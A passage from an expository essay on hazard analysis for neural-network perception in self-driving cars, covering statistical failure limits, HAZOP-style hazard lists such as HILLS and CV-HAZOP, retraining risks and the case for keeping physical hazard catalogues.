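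This limit covers failures of every kind, whether caused by fog, a long coat or a learned feature that nobody has discovered. A hazard list cannot provide such a figure. But the limit is an average over all scenes, so it doesn't show which scenes the failures occur in. A network with a failure rate below 0.1 per cent could still miss every wheelchair user, if wheelchair users appeared in fewer than one scene in 1,000. The calculation also gives every error the same weight. Willers and colleagues criticise ordinary performance measures for treating a pedestrian missed 500 metres away, which is harmless at 30 kilometres per hour, the same as one missed directly in front of the car.

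The scenes must also be independent. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they may all show the same street and the same four pedestrians. Testers who count these frames as 3,000 tests would claim a limit of 0.1 per cent from very little evidence. Even separate recordings from one district on one day are not fully independent, because they share clothing, kerbs and light.

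The mixture of scenes in the tests has to match the one the cars will meet. If a network passed on all 141 WildDash images, the formula would give a limit of about 2.1 per cent, but that figure would be meaningless for ordinary driving because the team picked the images for their hazards. This is why Burton asks for separate targeted tests. Abrecht and colleagues note that the mixture also changes with the seasons, with fashion and as sensors age. The network described earlier missed 2.8 per cent of pedestrians in summer and 18.8 per cent in winter, so a limit from summer tests would have been badly wrong for winter.

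A set of random images also loses its value when developers use it repeatedly. If they correct the network after each failure and retest it on the same images, a clean result eventually shows only that they have dealt with those images. The same problem arises when a team tests many networks and keeps the one that passes. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 3/n. Each has a 5 per cent chance of a clean result, so on average one will pass. Willers and colleagues therefore insist that nobody use the final evaluation images beforehand.

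Testing for very rare failures takes an impractical number of scenes. Showing that a failure occurs at most once per million scenes requires about 3 million independent scenes without a failure, and someone has to label each one correctly.

Engineers can combine random sampling with a hazard list. Developers who follow ISO 21448 divide the overall limit on risk into measurable targets for different classes of scenario, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Each entry in a hazard list can serve as one of these classes. If testers draw 300 independent scenes from the fog that cars will meet and see no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in fog is at most about 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that this limit holds in every one of the ten WildDash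 clusters, they need about 530 scenes per cluster, again with no failures. These tests still don't set a separate limit for scenes with long coats, which occur in all ten clusters.

Testers can use the same formula to estimate what share of a network's failures the list covers. They would collect failures from random scenes and check whether each one fits a useful entry. To say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of the network's failures fall outside the list, they need about 300 independent failures, all of which fit. If the network fails on one scene in 1,000, finding that many takes about 300,000 scenes. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as a fit, or they could stretch "unusual object" to cover every case. The result would apply only to the weights they tested.

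### Lists written for learned systems

Several groups have extended hazard analysis to the learned part of a system. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi, Conmy and colleagues present HILLS, a method that applies HAZOP separately to the whole system, to the development of the learned component and to the component's internal structure. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. In this example, the experts examine 11 parts, called nodes, including data collection, labelling and feature extraction.

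Qi and colleagues redefined some of the old guide words and added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". Applied to labelling, "wrong" means that people mislabelled images, which lowers accuracy, and the remedy is to check the labels. Applied to a dataset, "perturbed" means that an attacker has tampered with the training images. A list of light and weather conditions would include neither problem. The "algorithm" part of CV-HAZOP does include wrong labels, but HILLS requires the experts to examine each development step in turn.

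HILLS is less helpful with learned features. In its published examples, "wrong extracting" results from technical settings, such as an unsuitable learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. None of the examples involves a coincidence in the training data, such as pedestrians nearly always wearing trousers. The method is meant "to exhaustively cover all potential hazards", but Qi and colleagues don't compare their list with failures of the actual vehicle, and they concede that the choice of guide words is rather subjective. They also allow a team to skip the network's internal structure once it has found and dealt with all the hazards at the other levels, although a team can hardly know that it has found them all.

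A scientist at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator for safety at work, has tried out other guide words. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) applies them to a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. The presentation does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. Its worksheet has five rows:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
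|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | takes a reflective floor for open space | glare, sensor out of adjustment |
| Bias amplification | detects some objects poorly, such as dark ones | training data with too little variety |
| Overconfidence | attempts risky manoeuvres near obstacles | poorly tested confidence scores |
| Drift | performs worse over time | changed surroundings, ageing equipment |
| Generalisation failure | reacts wrongly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | few new situations in training |

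A physical list would already cover much of the first row, since CV-HAZOP has an entry for a mirrored scene that an algorithm takes for real. The row on dark objects adds a reason to check the training data, which a physical list would not give even if it included dark objects. No photograph can show "overconfidence", because it is a fault in the score that the network attaches to its answer.

Analysts can also broaden an existing guide word instead of adding a new one. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), the guide word "value", which originally meant that data had the wrong value, also covers sensor data that a robot misinterprets. The wording probably matters less than whether someone on the team knows how the developers trained the network.

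Willers and colleagues published a list of nine concerns about deep learning in 2020. They use "concern" to mean a source of insufficiencies or a property that makes a network's safety hard to judge. Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to 14 by splitting one broad concern into four and adding two new ones. One of the new concerns is about choices made while building the model, and the other is about mismatches between what developers intend, specify and build.

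On these mismatches, Abrecht and colleagues argue that two networks with the same measured performance can have completely different weaknesses. They offer no measurements, but Le and Cao's ten digit-reading networks are an example, with almost the same accuracy but very different robustness. Other concerns include poor labels, test images too similar to the training images, and a camera that differs from the one used for training. Engineers can use such a list to guide checks of the data and the training method. But "incomprehensibility" isn't a condition they can capture in an image, and even "insufficient coverage" doesn't specify which pedestrians are missing from the data.

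In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) start from the five kinds of insufficiency that Sämann and colleagues described. They assess each using two standard procedures for cars, one for accidental harm and one for deliberate attacks. This adds hazards that have little to do with visibility. A network may give the right answer too late for the car to brake, and an attacker could use flickering lights to slow the network further. A sticker on a vehicle might make the network see an empty road. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the severity and likelihood of these hazards by their own judgement and recommend using incident data or several experts in future.

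The long coat has a place in every one of these lists:

| List | Likely entry for the long coat | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|
| Physical part of CV-HAZOP | object with an unexpected texture | photograph unusual surfaces |
| HILLS | wrong extraction of features | locate the responsible layer |
| HSE trial guide words | generalisation failure | simulate new situations |
| Concerns about deep learning | insufficient coverage of the open world | find gaps in the data, monitor cars in use |
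| Five limitations | lack of generalisation | vary the training data, detect unfamiliar inputs |

The suggested actions differ, so a team that uses several lists would look for the problem in more places. Examining the network or the training data is more likely than photographing odd surfaces to reveal the reliance on trouser legs. But no entry would have led anyone to predict the coat.

Most of the researchers who compiled these lists are careful about claiming completeness. Chambers calls the adapted methods "only an initial step". Pavlitska and colleagues say they do not aim for an exhaustive assessment. Abrecht and colleagues call their list comprehensive, but they consider it impossible to anticipate all rare cases and expect every analysis of a network to remain incomplete. HILLS has the most ambitious aim, but no published test supports it.

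### Missed hazards in other industries

The chemical industry has used HAZOP for about 50 years, but published judgements of how many hazards a good team misses still differ, and they come mostly from experience rather than systematic counts. *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013) describes several ways a study can fall short of its desired outcome. The team leader is responsible for the quality of the review, but shortcomings in the organisation can also spoil it. According to *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), investigations of incidents and disasters indicate that hazard reviews miss some hazards, and the industry pays too little attention to this.

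Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads such studies, is more confident. It expects a well-run HAZOP to find most accident scenarios in advance and nearly all the major ones. It says that studies usually miss scenarios because the client did not want the team to examine certain operations, such as starting up the plant. The company has an interest in this conclusion. Its claim also depends on a long list of conditions, including an experienced leader and up-to-date plant diagrams, so when a team misses a hazard, somebody can nearly always point to a condition it did not meet.

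Experts listing hazards in a chemical plant can use a diagram that shows what each part is for. No such diagram exists for the learned features of a trained network, so even if hazard lists had a very good record in chemical plants, that record would not carry over to those features. The record might carry over to light, air and lenses, which experts understand about as well as they understand pumps and valves.

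A hazard list may also depend on how the analysts divide the system into parts. Primatech, also a consultancy, expects teams that divide the same plant differently to reach equivalent results, but acknowledges that nobody has proved this empirically. A second group of experts could test this for CV-HAZOP by repeating the analysis with its own locations and parameters and comparing the two lists.

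### What changes after retraining

Developers will retrain most perception networks many times. Willers and colleagues recommend a cycle in which cars send unfamiliar images to a data centre, developers train and test a new version there, and the cars receive it over the air or in a workshop. Retraining changes the network's weights, and the 3/n limit, like every other test result, holds only for the weights that were tested.

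Retraining can affect images that have nothing to do with its purpose, so it is risky to repeat only the tests that concern the change. If developers added pictures of long coats, for example, testing only long coats could miss new failures elsewhere. Abrecht and colleagues note that extra data for under-represented cases may change the results on other cases, and that training a network to resist adversarial changes can make it less robust to some ordinary disturbances. New failures may not show up in the average accuracy, which stays the same if an update repairs 100 failures and introduces 100 others.

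Once developers train a network on the picture of the long coat, a pass on that picture shows little more than that the network can handle one it has already seen. The entry "long coat" can stay in the catalogue, but testers need new photographs of other people in other coats. The test record therefore also has to show which images developers have used for training.

Some checks are necessary even when the weights stay the same. Chambers recommends reassessing a system throughout its life instead of once before release, and also whenever certain events occur, such as a camera being replaced or a new type of vehicle appearing on the road. Chambers also warns that scheduled or event-driven reviews can miss risks that build up gradually, so engineers need to monitor performance between reviews.

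### Reasons to keep the physical list

Defenders of hazard catalogues point out that the physical part of a catalogue outlasts any one network. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, 2023) extends the approach to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cameras and lidar both depend on how light interacts with objects, so one condition may disturb both. A carmaker that adds lidar as a backup for the camera may therefore gain less safety than expected. An analysis of a single network's learned features would not reveal this shared weakness, because the problem arises before either sensor delivers its data.

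Engineers also need the list when they plan which images to collect, often before they have a network to examine. Zendel argues that test data for deep learning and for older algorithms needs comparable scrutiny, and notes that there are few methods for judging how complete a dataset is. With so few methods, even a measure that covers only nameable conditions is valuable. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger keep the catalogue open and invite anyone to improve it, so other companies can test for a hazard that one company discovers.

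Outsiders can audit a list of physical hazards. Every row of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has a number, a location, a guide word and a consequence. Row 2, for example, covers scenes with more light sources than expected and therefore too few shadows, which can confuse algorithms that use shadows. A regulator without access to the network's weights can ask the manufacturer for this row's test images and check them and the results. If the manufacturer also supplies the results of independent random tests on the same network version, the regulator can see how the network copes with the listed conditions and how often it might fail for unlisted reasons.
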